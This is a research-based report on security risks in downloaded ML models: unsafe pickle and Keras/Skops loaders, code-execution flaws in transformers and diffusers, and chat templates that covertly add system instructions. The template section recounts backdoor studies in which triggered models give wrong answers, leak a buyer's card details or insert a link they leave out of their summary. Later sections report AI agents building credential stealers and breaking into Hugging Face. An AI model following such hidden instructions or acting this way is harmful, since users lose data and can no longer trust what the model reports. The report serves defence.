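The danger depends on what the loader does with the file's contents. A JSON file could contain three entries: the module `builtins`, the function `print` and the input "hello". These are only text until a loader looks up the named function in the named module and calls it with the input. The word "hello" then appears on the screen, as it did with the pickle file. An attacker could replace `print` with the name of another function.

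Keras and Skops have to turn names in a model file into live Python objects, so their security depends on how carefully they check each name before using it. The Safetensors loader also reads names from a file's JSON header, but it uses them only as labels for arrays.

Other JSON formats can be fairly safe if the model has a simple enough structure. XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, can save its models as JSON without any executable code because the library already contains the rules for building the trees. ONNX, which isn't based on JSON, describes a model using a limited set of mathematical operations. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever notation it uses. Because ONNX limits the operations a model can use, many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it, and it is much better suited to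 running a model than to training one further.

### Six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues found the six flaws by manually searching both projects' source code for places where the checks fell short. Five let a model file run code during loading, and the sixth let it run code while a tool was preparing the model's documentation.

| Where | What the software did wrong | Fix |
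|---|---|---|
| Keras, names in `config.json` | Accepted functions from outside Keras as if they were layers | Version 3.9 accepts names only from a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras, Lambda layers | Let the file call Keras's own internal functions, including one that switches safe mode off | Keras accepts only objects designed to be saved in its models, and blocks several internal functions |
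| Keras, older HDF5 files | Ignored `safe_mode=True` and gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too |
| Skops, access to an object's methods | Checked the type that the file declared, but not the method or attribute it went on to use | Version 0.12.0 compares the declared type with the real one and shows the user what the file wants to access |
| Skops, Python's operator functions | Checked a two-part name, then ignored the first part | Version 0.12.0 requires the first part to be the real module |
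| Skops, model card tool | Switched silently to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a ZIP archive | Version 0.13.0 does this only if the user permits it |

The flaws received seven entries in the public CVE register of security vulnerabilities, two of them for the Lambda problem. Their severity scores ranged from 7.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Before this work, the register had no entry for the `.keras` format or `safe_mode` and only one for Skops, probably because few people had looked for flaws.

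The first two Keras flaws show how hard it is to patch a loader of this kind. After the first report, the developers restricted model files to a trusted set of modules, mostly Keras itself. But Keras is a large library, and the researchers found functions in it that an attacker could combine to get around this restriction. The developers then had to limit which parts of Keras a file could use.

Two of the flaws in Skops undermined the user's review because the loader did something other than what the user had approved. However carefully they checked, a user could approve a name as ordinary as `int`, Python's integer type, and still let the attacker's code run.

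The remaining two flaws arose because both projects had built protections for a new format but still loaded an older one that lacked them. Skops chose how to load a file based on its contents rather than its name, so a file ending in `.skops` could be a pickle. Exploits for some of the six flaws also got past Hugging Face's scanners.

Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, marked the problem in the HDF5 report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier whose makers treat any way through it as a vulnerability. The team added that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name" and that a truly safe mode for this purpose wasn't really possible in Python. It wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

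The team also said that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might see the matter differently. The developers accepted the problem and fixed it when the researchers wrote to them directly. So `safe_mode` still gets repairs, and leaving it on is better than switching it off. But Google's position is a good reason not to rely on the setting when opening a stranger's Keras file on an important machine. Most respondents in the researchers' survey had concluded from the setting's name that they could rely on it.

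Many users don't have the fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Some of these downloads probably come from automated systems that nobody has updated, but those systems also load models.

### PickleBall

PyTorch has one allowlist for all libraries. It is too narrow for some, such as Flair, but widening it to suit every library would give all model files access to functions that only a few need. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

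The idea depends on knowing what kind of object the file should contain. A model made with Flair should load as an instance of one of Flair's model classes, and Flair's source code shows most of what such an object contains. PickleBall analyzes that code without running it.

1. It starts from the model's class and puts it in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method names, and adds the types of that function's inputs to the queue.
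3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

For example, a simple model class might have an array as its only attribute, and the array class might reference a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall permits the model class, then examines the array and permits the reading function. It finds no function that runs system commands, because a benign model of that class doesn't need one.

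PickleBall produces two lists, one of things the file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, it permitted 1,816 imports and 61 calls. The second list matters more for security, because a file that can import a class but not call functions can do little more than create an empty object.

A replacement for Python's pickle module then enforces the lists. If a file tries to import something that isn't permitted, the replacement substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Gaps in the analysis therefore don't always stop a model from running, because many models carry leftover training information that isn't needed to run them.

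PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, nearly all of which earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face. It loaded 201 of 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's `weights_only`. The total combines libraries with very different results.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
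| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

All 95 models that `weights_only` refused came from four libraries, and PickleBall loaded 46 of them. PickleBall refused 51 models, 44 of them YOLO models. The researchers traced these 44 refusals to models that refer to the same component sometimes by its full name and sometimes by a shortened one. Outside the two YOLO libraries, PickleBall refused only 7 of 189 harmless models, about 4%. Its overall refusal rate of a fifth therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models the researchers included, and fixing the naming problem could reduce it a lot.

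The lists take little time to make or use. Making them took a median of 14 seconds per library, and this has to be repeated only when the library changes. Loading took 1.75% longer at the median. The analysis wasn't fully automatic, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could handle it, and they reused the `weights_only` list for PyTorch's own components.

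PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files deserves some caution, because the attackers wrote those files for ordinary pickle and had no reason to prepare for PickleBall. A more determined attacker could try to do damage using only permitted functions, by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected inputs. Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall doesn't prevent this, and that they know of no such attack so far. PickleBall also requires the user to know which library the model belongs to and to trust that library.

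### How far safetensors has replaced pickle

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, and most leading open-weight language models use it. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that the main programs for running such models support it directly. Pickle is still in use, but measures of how widely it is used differ depending on what they count.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in that format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. That figure overstates users' exposure to pickle files, since 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors,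 and many of these users will have loaded the safer file.

Qin and colleagues found that pickle was much less common among newer models. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including models from OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia. The most popular of the 929 had 7.2 million downloads a month.

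Kellas and colleagues' 45% figure for pickle covers popular models of every age, while Qin and colleagues' 9% figure, from a year later, covers only new ones, so the two don't show that pickle use fell by that much in a year. The earlier study also identified pickle by file extension, while the later one tested doubtful files, but this can't explain much of the gap, because only 580 of the 10,125 suspect files turned out not to be pickle. The most likely explanation is that most publishers of new models have moved to other formats, while older models that people still use have kept their pickle files.

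Estimates of safetensors use across all models, popular or not, are harder to reconcile. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* reports over 700,000 safetensors models on Hugging Face in 2025, which would be roughly a third of the hub. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier study that put adoption at 6.6%. The two figures probably come from different periods and counting methods. In the February 2026 data of *Learning From the Best*, safetensors was only slightly more common among the most downloaded models than among the least downloaded.

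Pickle has survived largely because of habit and default settings. PyTorch's save function still produces pickle unless the developer chooses otherwise. Pickle can also store almost any Python object, which suits researchers who want to save an unfinished experiment with all its settings and resume it later. Libraries such as Flair and YOLO save whole model objects, so to drop pickle, their developers would have to redesign how they save and load models while still supporting users' existing files. Publishers who convert a model to another format often leave the pickle version in the repository for people with older software.

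PyTorch may stop saving models as pickle files by default. In April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, the organisation that oversees PyTorch, and Hugging Face said the two teams were working towards using the format in PyTorch itself. If PyTorch saved models as safetensors by default, most new pickle files would probably disappear, even if users gave no thought to security. Existing pickle files would stay on the hub, and people would continue to load them.

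## Code, settings and chat templates shipped with the weights

Loading a model repository can run a stranger's code on the user's machine even if the weights are in safetensors format and there are no pickle files. The code may be in Python files shipped with the weights, or a line in the settings file may make the loading library fetch it from elsewhere. The chat template can also do harm solely through the text it adds to the model's prompt.

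### What `trust_remote_code` permits

When a model has an unusual architecture, its `config.json` lists which Python file in the repository defines each part. With `trust_remote_code=True`, the transformers library imports those files before it reads any weights, and importing a Python file runs it.

A user might grant this permission because the model needs a new way of calculating attention, but it covers all the other code in the same file too. Siddiq and colleagues found no hub that fully isolates custom code while a model loads. The setting covers only code that the library imports, not scripts that users run themselves. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI repository included a script that fetched password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) warned anyone who had run the script by hand.

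Only a small share of repositories have custom code, but Siddiq and colleagues counted about 46,000 across five hubs. Hugging Face had 36,697, or 1.74% of its repositories. The shares were higher on two smaller hubs, at 3.2% for OpenCSG and 4.65% for ModelScope. Every repository on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub relies on custom code, but the two hubs had only 42 between them. The total probably includes some models that would load without their Python files, because the researchers identified custom code mainly by tags and file names.

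Publishers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to major releases such as DeepSeek-R1, which other people adapted and re-uploaded. Many repositories therefore probably contain Python copied from a well-known developer, and a user can't tell from a file's name whether the uploader changed it.

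### Why most warnings about custom code aren't attacks

Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from these repositories. Many were leftovers or training scripts, so the researchers traced which files could be reached when a model loads and kept those 67,009. They scanned them with Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, which check for insecure programming, and YARA, which checks for patterns that resemble known malware.

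| Tool | Hugging Face repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement | 78% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison that could leak a secret through its timing | 98% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code | 42% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D-drawing file format | 83% |

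An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false, for example if an array has the wrong number of columns. Bandit flags these statements because Python can run with them switched off, so programmers shouldn't rely on them for important checks. That advice is reasonable, but an `assert` that checks an array's shape is not a security threat.

Bandit's second most common warning, with 10,097 cases, was for passwords written into the code. The tool guesses from variable names, including `token`, which in security means a kind of password. In a language model, a token is a piece of text, so most of these warnings are probably false.

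The same confusion may explain CodeQL's 34,132 timing warnings. If a program compares a password one character at a time, a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password. This matters for a website with a login page, but a model loading on someone's laptop usually has no password to check. Siddiq and colleagues take the warnings as a sign of weak security habits, which seems too harsh if the code was only comparing ordinary text.

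YARA's most common finding has no obvious connection with malware. The next most common, with 1,260 matches each, were signs of code that checks whether it is running inside a virtual machine. Malware sometimes makes this check to hide from researchers, but some ordinary software makes it too. Siddiq and colleagues don't treat the matches as confirmed attacks.

Semgrep's more serious warnings include 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as Python, and 1,557 uses of PyTorch functions that rely on pickle. An attacker who controlled the text or the pickle file could take over the program.

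But even a real weakness of this kind is little evidence that the publisher is malicious. These tools look for mistakes by honest programmers that an outsider could exploit. A malicious publisher doesn't need a mistake, because the user has already agreed to run whatever is in the file. A few lines of well-written code that read a password and send it to a website might pass all three programming checks. The study didn't confirm any attacks, and its methods couldn't show that the 46,000 repositories were free of them.

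### Flaws that let repositories run code without permission

`trust_remote_code` is off by default, and users who leave it off expect the library not to run any Python from the repository. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries that let such code run anyway. The table lists four entries from the public CVE register. Diffusers is the company's library for image generators and similar models.

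| Flaw | What a repository could do | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Use a field in `config.json` to make the library download and run a program | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package installed | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Include a Python file with a particular name, which the library ran automatically | diffusers 0.37.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Change its settings after the permission check but before loading | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
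| CVE-2026-44513 | Supply code through three routes that skipped the check | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

The first flaw involved kernels, small programs that speed up a particular calculation. Transformers could download them from the hub, and a malicious settings file could specify which one. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives the range of versions shown in the table in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Huggingface Transformers via Config Injection*. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, so users of older versions should update too.

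Versions with the flaw were current for about six months, from August 2025 to March 2026. According to an article on longform.social, people were still downloading them 7 to 8 million times a week when the flaw became public, about a quarter of all installations. The number of exposed machines was lower, because the attack also required the `kernels` package.

Transformers 5.2.0 had another flaw of this type. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the loader for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two pictures, let the repository's settings override the user's. Those settings could therefore grant the permission that the user had refused.

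Zafran, a security company, found the diffusers flaws, which *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) made public in July. The flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code when it downloaded a repository but imported the code later. Any route that skipped the download, such as loading a copy already saved on disk, also skipped the check.

The timing flaw came from the same gap. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the library read the settings in one request and fetched the files in another, about 0.3 seconds later in Zafran's tests. An attacker targeting one particular user would rarely hit that moment. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly change the settings, catch some of the people downloading it, and then restore the settings, leaving the current version clean. The US agency CISA knew of a demonstration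 but no real attack, according to its assessment in *CVE-2026-45804* (GCVE, 2026).

Hugging Face released the fix on 1 May, about six weeks after Zafran's first report. The fix moved the check to the point where the library imports the Python code, so every route to that import now goes through the check. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still one of the most useful things a user can do, but how well it protects them depends on the installed version of the library.

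### How a chat template can add hidden instructions

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Templates need these features for ordinary work, such as laying out the conversation differently when the model can use a calculator or when the user attaches a picture.

A template can use the same features to search the user's latest message for a phrase and, if the phrase appears, add a sentence to the system message. The system message contains standing instructions that come before the conversation, and developers train models to give it more weight than the user's messages. The hidden recommendation in the earlier banking example would go in the system message.

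None of this needs a software flaw. Templates are meant to add text, the loading program runs them correctly, and the model follows instructions as it was trained to. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, did have a flaw that let templates run commands on the computer. Its makers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. A restricted template can't access the user's files itself, but it can still add instructions to the model's input, and the model may have tools that can access those files.

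A change to the chat template is harder to notice inside a GGUF file than in a safetensors repository, where the template is a separate file, but the attack works in both.

### Tests of malicious templates

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such attacks work on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They changed only the template, adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can have hundreds.

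In the main test, the models answered factual questions. If the user's message included the phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template added an instruction to give plausible wrong answers. The researchers tested each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the phrase, using 500 questions for each combination. This let them separate the effect of the attack from any effect of the phrase.

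Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no phrase, and 15% with the altered template and the phrase. With only the altered template or only the phrase, accuracy differed from the original by less than two percentage points on average, so a user who tested the model without the phrase would have found nothing wrong. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, for example, one model answered "a doctor" when the correct answer was "a priest".

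Larger models were often more vulnerable. With the attack active, the smallest Llama model got 19% of the questions right, while the largest, with 70 billion weights, got 0.2%. Qwen3-4B was the least vulnerable, getting 68% right. Fogel and colleagues think that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better, but say their data don't establish the cause.

In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include a particular web link in the answer. On average, models included a visible link in 90% of triggered answers, a link hidden in the page's code in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. They never included the link without the trigger. Results were similar in all four loading programs tested, as expected, since each runs the template it finds in the file.

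An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a browser or a command line. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, two of the three models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%, but in many of the other runs it failed only because it ran out of space while reasoning or concentrated on the user's request. Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages made almost no difference, because the attacker's instruction came from the template. On another benchmark, one defence cut a model's rate of carrying out the attacker's task from 83% to 36%, but the model could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

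Fogel and colleagues also tried two complete attacks with test data. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers in all four triggered trials, then finished the purchase normally. A coding agent built a web application and added a link to the researchers' script, without mentioning the link in its summary. These trials show that the attacks are possible, but there were too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

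The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scan of a representative one gave no warning. They had told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025, and it replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, said that users were responsible for reviewing what they download. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text. That attack also uses the template to hide instructions in the system message.

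The most direct defence is to compare the template with the one the original developer published, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They consider the comparison impractical for a whole hub, because many honest publishers change templates, for instance to fix the layout or add safety instructions. It is practical for someone choosing a single model, since the few changed lines are plain text. Even for a hub, the task may be smaller than it sounds, because the researchers found only 3,130 different templates among about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026.

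### The five GGUF repositories of November 2026

The first known attacks of this type on Hugging Face came to light in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Malspark, a security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

An account named Mir2k uploaded two models advertised as uncensored. Each GGUF file contained, after the weights, a hidden Windows program that would give an outsider control of the computer. Loading programs read only the parts of a GGUF file that the header describes, so they ignored the extra data. The official safetensors loader would have rejected a file with any extra data at the end.

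The hidden program couldn't start by itself. On 26 November, days after the uploads, Mir2k changed both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it would unpack and start the program. Anyone who had checked the templates before that date would have found nothing. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that copies downloaded earlier contain the program but not the instruction that leads to it.

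The other account, timdedid, had three models aimed at coding agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack relied on the agent being able to run commands without asking for permission, since a model in an ordinary chat program could only have written about the script.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody had noticed the models before the scan. They were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

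The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too high, which Düzgün partly acknowledges by noting that the hub counts downloads rather than people. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and their templates were harmless until the day of the scan. After that, infection still required someone to run a strange command that appeared at the top of every answer. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

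### The credential stealers built by an AI agent

JFrog, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, reported a different campaign on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its findings. A new account had uploaded a supposed version of Llama 3.2 that contained code for stealing passwords and keys.

The repository had three ways of running the code: custom Python files, two pickle files, and a template designed to break out of its restrictions. PyTorch's current default settings would have blocked the pickle files, and transformers would have contained the template. The Python files were the only remaining way, and they ran only if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

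Once running, the code collected environment variables, which are settings that programs on a server can read, often including passwords. It also looked for a token that gives access to other machines in the same cluster. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic went to a site that a machine-learning server would normally contact.

The malware first stole secrets from the attacker's own computer, where it had been made, and a test run posted them fourteen seconds after the upload. JFrog concluded from these secrets that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, had built the repository using the model GPT-5.4. The leak included the agent's access key and database password, but JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

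Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second malicious model. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face gave no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, nine of which were failed experiments. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else.

### Running models in isolation

Users can't reliably judge a stranger's Python by reading it, and the scans missed much of what these attackers uploaded. Users can instead assume that a model may run harmful code, and load it where such code can do little damage. This reduces *L*, the loss from an attack in the earlier calculation, even if nobody recognises the attack.

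A container is an isolated part of a computer that has its own files and settings but shares the main operating system. A virtual machine can be used in much the same way. It has its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of, but it takes more memory and effort to run.

1. Download a fixed version of the repository, without loading it.
2. Copy the files into a container or virtual machine that has no passwords or keys, no access to the user's own folders, and no network connection.
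3. Load the model there, and let only the conversation pass in and out.

In an isolated environment with no credentials or outbound network access, the credential stealer described by JFrog would have found nothing worth taking and couldn't have sent anything out. The same protection applies to malicious pickle files and to code run through the flaws in transformers and diffusers, because isolation doesn't depend on how the code starts.

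Running untrusted code on a separate machine protects very little if that machine holds credentials for other systems. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face by getting code from a dataset to run on one of the company's processing machines. From there they stole credentials for its cloud services and clusters.

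Isolation takes extra time and is less convenient. Large models need a graphics card, and giving a virtual machine access to one can be awkward. Custom code that fetches extra files during loading will fail without a network, so the user has to find and download those files first. Someone trying out a dozen models in an afternoon may decide that isolation isn't worth the trouble, although a company can set up the environment once for all its staff.

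Some uses also need network access. An administrator can then allow only certain destinations, but allowing all traffic to Hugging Face would have let JFrog's credential stealer send out its data. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the hub but not upload to it.

Isolation doesn't help once the model's output leaves the container. If a user copies a command from the chat and runs it on their ordinary computer, it runs with all their usual permissions. Mir2k's command would probably have failed there, since it needed the model file on the same machine, but a command that downloaded its program from the internet would have worked. The script link in Fogel and colleagues' coding test did its damage in the browsers of people who visited the finished site. Their shopping agent needed both a network connection and the buyer's card number to do its job.

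## The checks hubs run on uploads and what they promise users

Few people isolate every model they try, so most rely on the hub's checks. Hugging Face checks uploads more thoroughly than the other hubs researchers have studied. But it mainly responds to dangerous files by warning users, and its terms of service put the risk on whoever downloads them.

### From upload to label on Hugging Face

When a publisher uploads files, such as a training script and `pytorch_model.bin` (a pickle file of weights), the hub saves the changes to the repository as a commit. Each commit starts a round of checks.

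| Check | What it examines | What it looks for | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Every file | Known malware | Anyone who visits the repository |
| Picklescan | Pickle files | Functions and classes the file would import | Anyone who visits the repository |
| TruffleHog | Every upload | Passwords and access keys | The publisher, by email |
| Guardian, from the company Protect AI | Files in public repositories | Known types of attack on model files | Anyone who visits the repository |
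| JFrog's scanner | Model files | Malicious code | Anyone who visits the repository |

ClamAV catches many dangerous files but not pickle attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A malicious pickle can work just by calling functions already on the user's machine, so it may contain no known malware.

Picklescan covers some of that gap. It reads the instructions in `pytorch_model.bin` without running them and lists every import. For the six-instruction file in the earlier example, the list would have one entry, the `print` function from Python's `builtins` module. The hub shows the list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious, so a user who knows Python can see some of the evidence as well as the verdict. Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

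Picklescan can also fail to recognise a pickle file. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle under several file extensions, Picklescan flagged some copies and classed others as "not a pickle". Both outside scanners caught the version used in the researchers' main test, and the hub labelled that version "Unsafe".

TruffleHog mostly protects the publisher. If a training script contains a cloud password, TruffleHog tries it with the cloud provider, and the publisher gets an email if the password works. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* says that a password that fails this test may still be real, for instance if a network error interrupted the attempt. Downloaders benefit indirectly, because a stranger who found the publisher's Hugging Face key in a script might be able to replace the model.

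Guardian, one of the two outside scanners, checks for a defined set of threats. The other, from JFrog, analyses any code it finds in a model file to decide whether that code is malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog aims to reduce false positives, since code in a weights file is often harmless.

The hub then gives the file a single label. Digregorio and colleagues found that this label is the most severe result from any scanner, so one "Unsafe" outweighs three clean results. This rule helped with one of their Keras attacks, which only Guardian detected.

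Using the worst result from any scanner reduces missed attacks but adds false alarms. If four scanners each missed half of all attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, the combined label would miss about 6%. If each also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, the label would wrongly flag about 3.9%. The real benefit is smaller because scanners often fail on the same files, such as the Skops files that none of them could read. A "safe" label therefore means only that no scanner reported a problem.

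### Files without a label, and files that change

A file is already on the hub before its antivirus scan finishes, which can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file passed. One of Digregorio and colleagues' test files stayed "Queued" and never got a final label, even after they uploaded it again.

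Every change to a file is a commit, so a changed file gets a new scan. Mir2k's edits to its chat templates in November should have triggered one, but a new scan helps only if the scanner can recognise what changed.

Hugging Face's documentation is less clear about whether the hub rescans unchanged files when its scanners improve. An older version of *Malware Scanning* mentioned scans on visits to a repository page as well as at each commit, while the current version mentions only commits. If the hub scans only at commits, a file uploaded before ClamAV could detect its malware might keep a clean result until the publisher next changed the repository. However, Hugging Face may rescan old files without documenting it.

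### What happens after a bad result

An "Unsafe" label doesn't normally prevent a download. Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file, but its scanning documentation doesn't mention blocking downloads. The documentation links to a public example repository containing an infected file, so Hugging Face doesn't automatically remove files that fail a scan.

Once the owner deletes the file, the repository appears as safe again. But the file normally remains in the repository's history, so someone who requests an earlier version may still receive it.

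A warning on a web page also doesn't reach an automated system that fetches files directly. Companies can add their own check between the hub and that system. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule for the company's package-management service that rejects a Hugging Face model unless the scan is complete and the result is "SAFE". The rule blocks both flagged models and those without a result, but it still lets through anything the scanners failed to recognise.

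Users can report a repository from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other", with no separate choice for malware. The report opens a public discussion, so other users can see the concern, but an attacker can also see that somebody has noticed. Reports about individual comments go to the moderation team instead.

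Hugging Face prohibits malware. Its content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, makes malicious code "subject to immediate action". The hub can remove the content and suspend the account, and a publisher who disagrees can complain by email.

In the two November cases, Hugging Face disabled the malicious repositories within about a day of the researchers' reports, but finding the models took longer. According to Faisal, Mir2k's two models were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, so they had been available for five and three days when Düzgün published the findings.

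Neither the moderation page nor the malware page describes a procedure for notifying past downloaders. Contacting them all would be difficult, because anyone can download an ordinary public model without an account, but Hugging Face could at least email people who were logged in. In November, Düzgün advised past downloaders to check their computers for traces of the malware and scan saved GGUF files with a free tool, gguf-radar. An ordinary antivirus scan could miss the compressed copy of the Windows program. gguf-radar can also rebuild a clean file without changing the weights, but people had to read a security blog to learn about it.

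Users also depend on the hub's own security, because an intruder could replace a file without hijacking the publisher's account. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### How other hubs compare

Digregorio and colleagues found no documented malware scanning on Kaggle Models or PyTorch Hub, and Siddiq and colleagues found none on PyTorch Hub, ModelScope or OpenCSG.

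| Hub | Who can publish | What users get instead of scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Models | Any user | Isolated online notebooks for running models |
| ModelScope | Any user | A warning about custom code, after the download |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |
| OpenCSG | Any user | Community guidelines |

A hub may scan files without documenting it, and any of these four may have added checks since the studies. But users can't sensibly rely on a check they have no reason to think exists. Kaggle's notebooks protect users because harmful code runs on Kaggle's machines, but this doesn't help someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer.

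The PyTorch team reviews additions to PyTorch Hub's official list, but the loading function also accepts GitHub repositories that aren't on the list. If a repository is malicious, GitHub has to deal with it. Under its policy on active malware, GitHub contacts project owners about restrictions where possible and lets them appeal.

Scanning for malware has little effect on carelessly written code. In Siddiq and colleagues' study, Semgrep flagged 4.5% of the custom-code repositories on OpenCSG, 4.6% on Hugging Face, 15.9% on ModelScope and 38.5% on PyTorch Hub, though the PyTorch Hub figure represents only 10 of 26 repositories. Hugging Face and OpenCSG run very different checks but have almost the same rate, probably because Hugging Face's scanners look for attacks rather than programming mistakes.

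Neither study covered Ollama. As the copy left there in November showed, removing a model from one hub does nothing about copies on another.

### What the terms of service promise

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company provides its services and content "as is" and doesn't promise that they will be secure or free of viruses. Users download at their own risk and are solely responsible for any resulting damage. Publishers are solely responsible for what they upload. Users who see a green label may nevertheless think that Hugging Face is vouching for the file.

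If a user does have a claim, the terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and data. They cap other damages at what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. A company that lost $100,000 to a malicious model, the figure used in the earlier example, could recover at most $50 if it had used the free hub. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Users must bring claims in New York within a year.

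The terms took effect on 15 September 2022. ConductAtlas began saving copies in May 2026 and had recorded no change by 21 October. Terms like these are common for free online services and don't show that Hugging Face is careless. But they mean a wrong "Safe" label costs the company very little in damages, so its main reason to improve the labels is its reputation.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws adopted in October 2024 place duties on companies that supply software commercially. Neither requires a hub to scan what strangers upload.

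The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess their products' security risks, build them securely and fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period.

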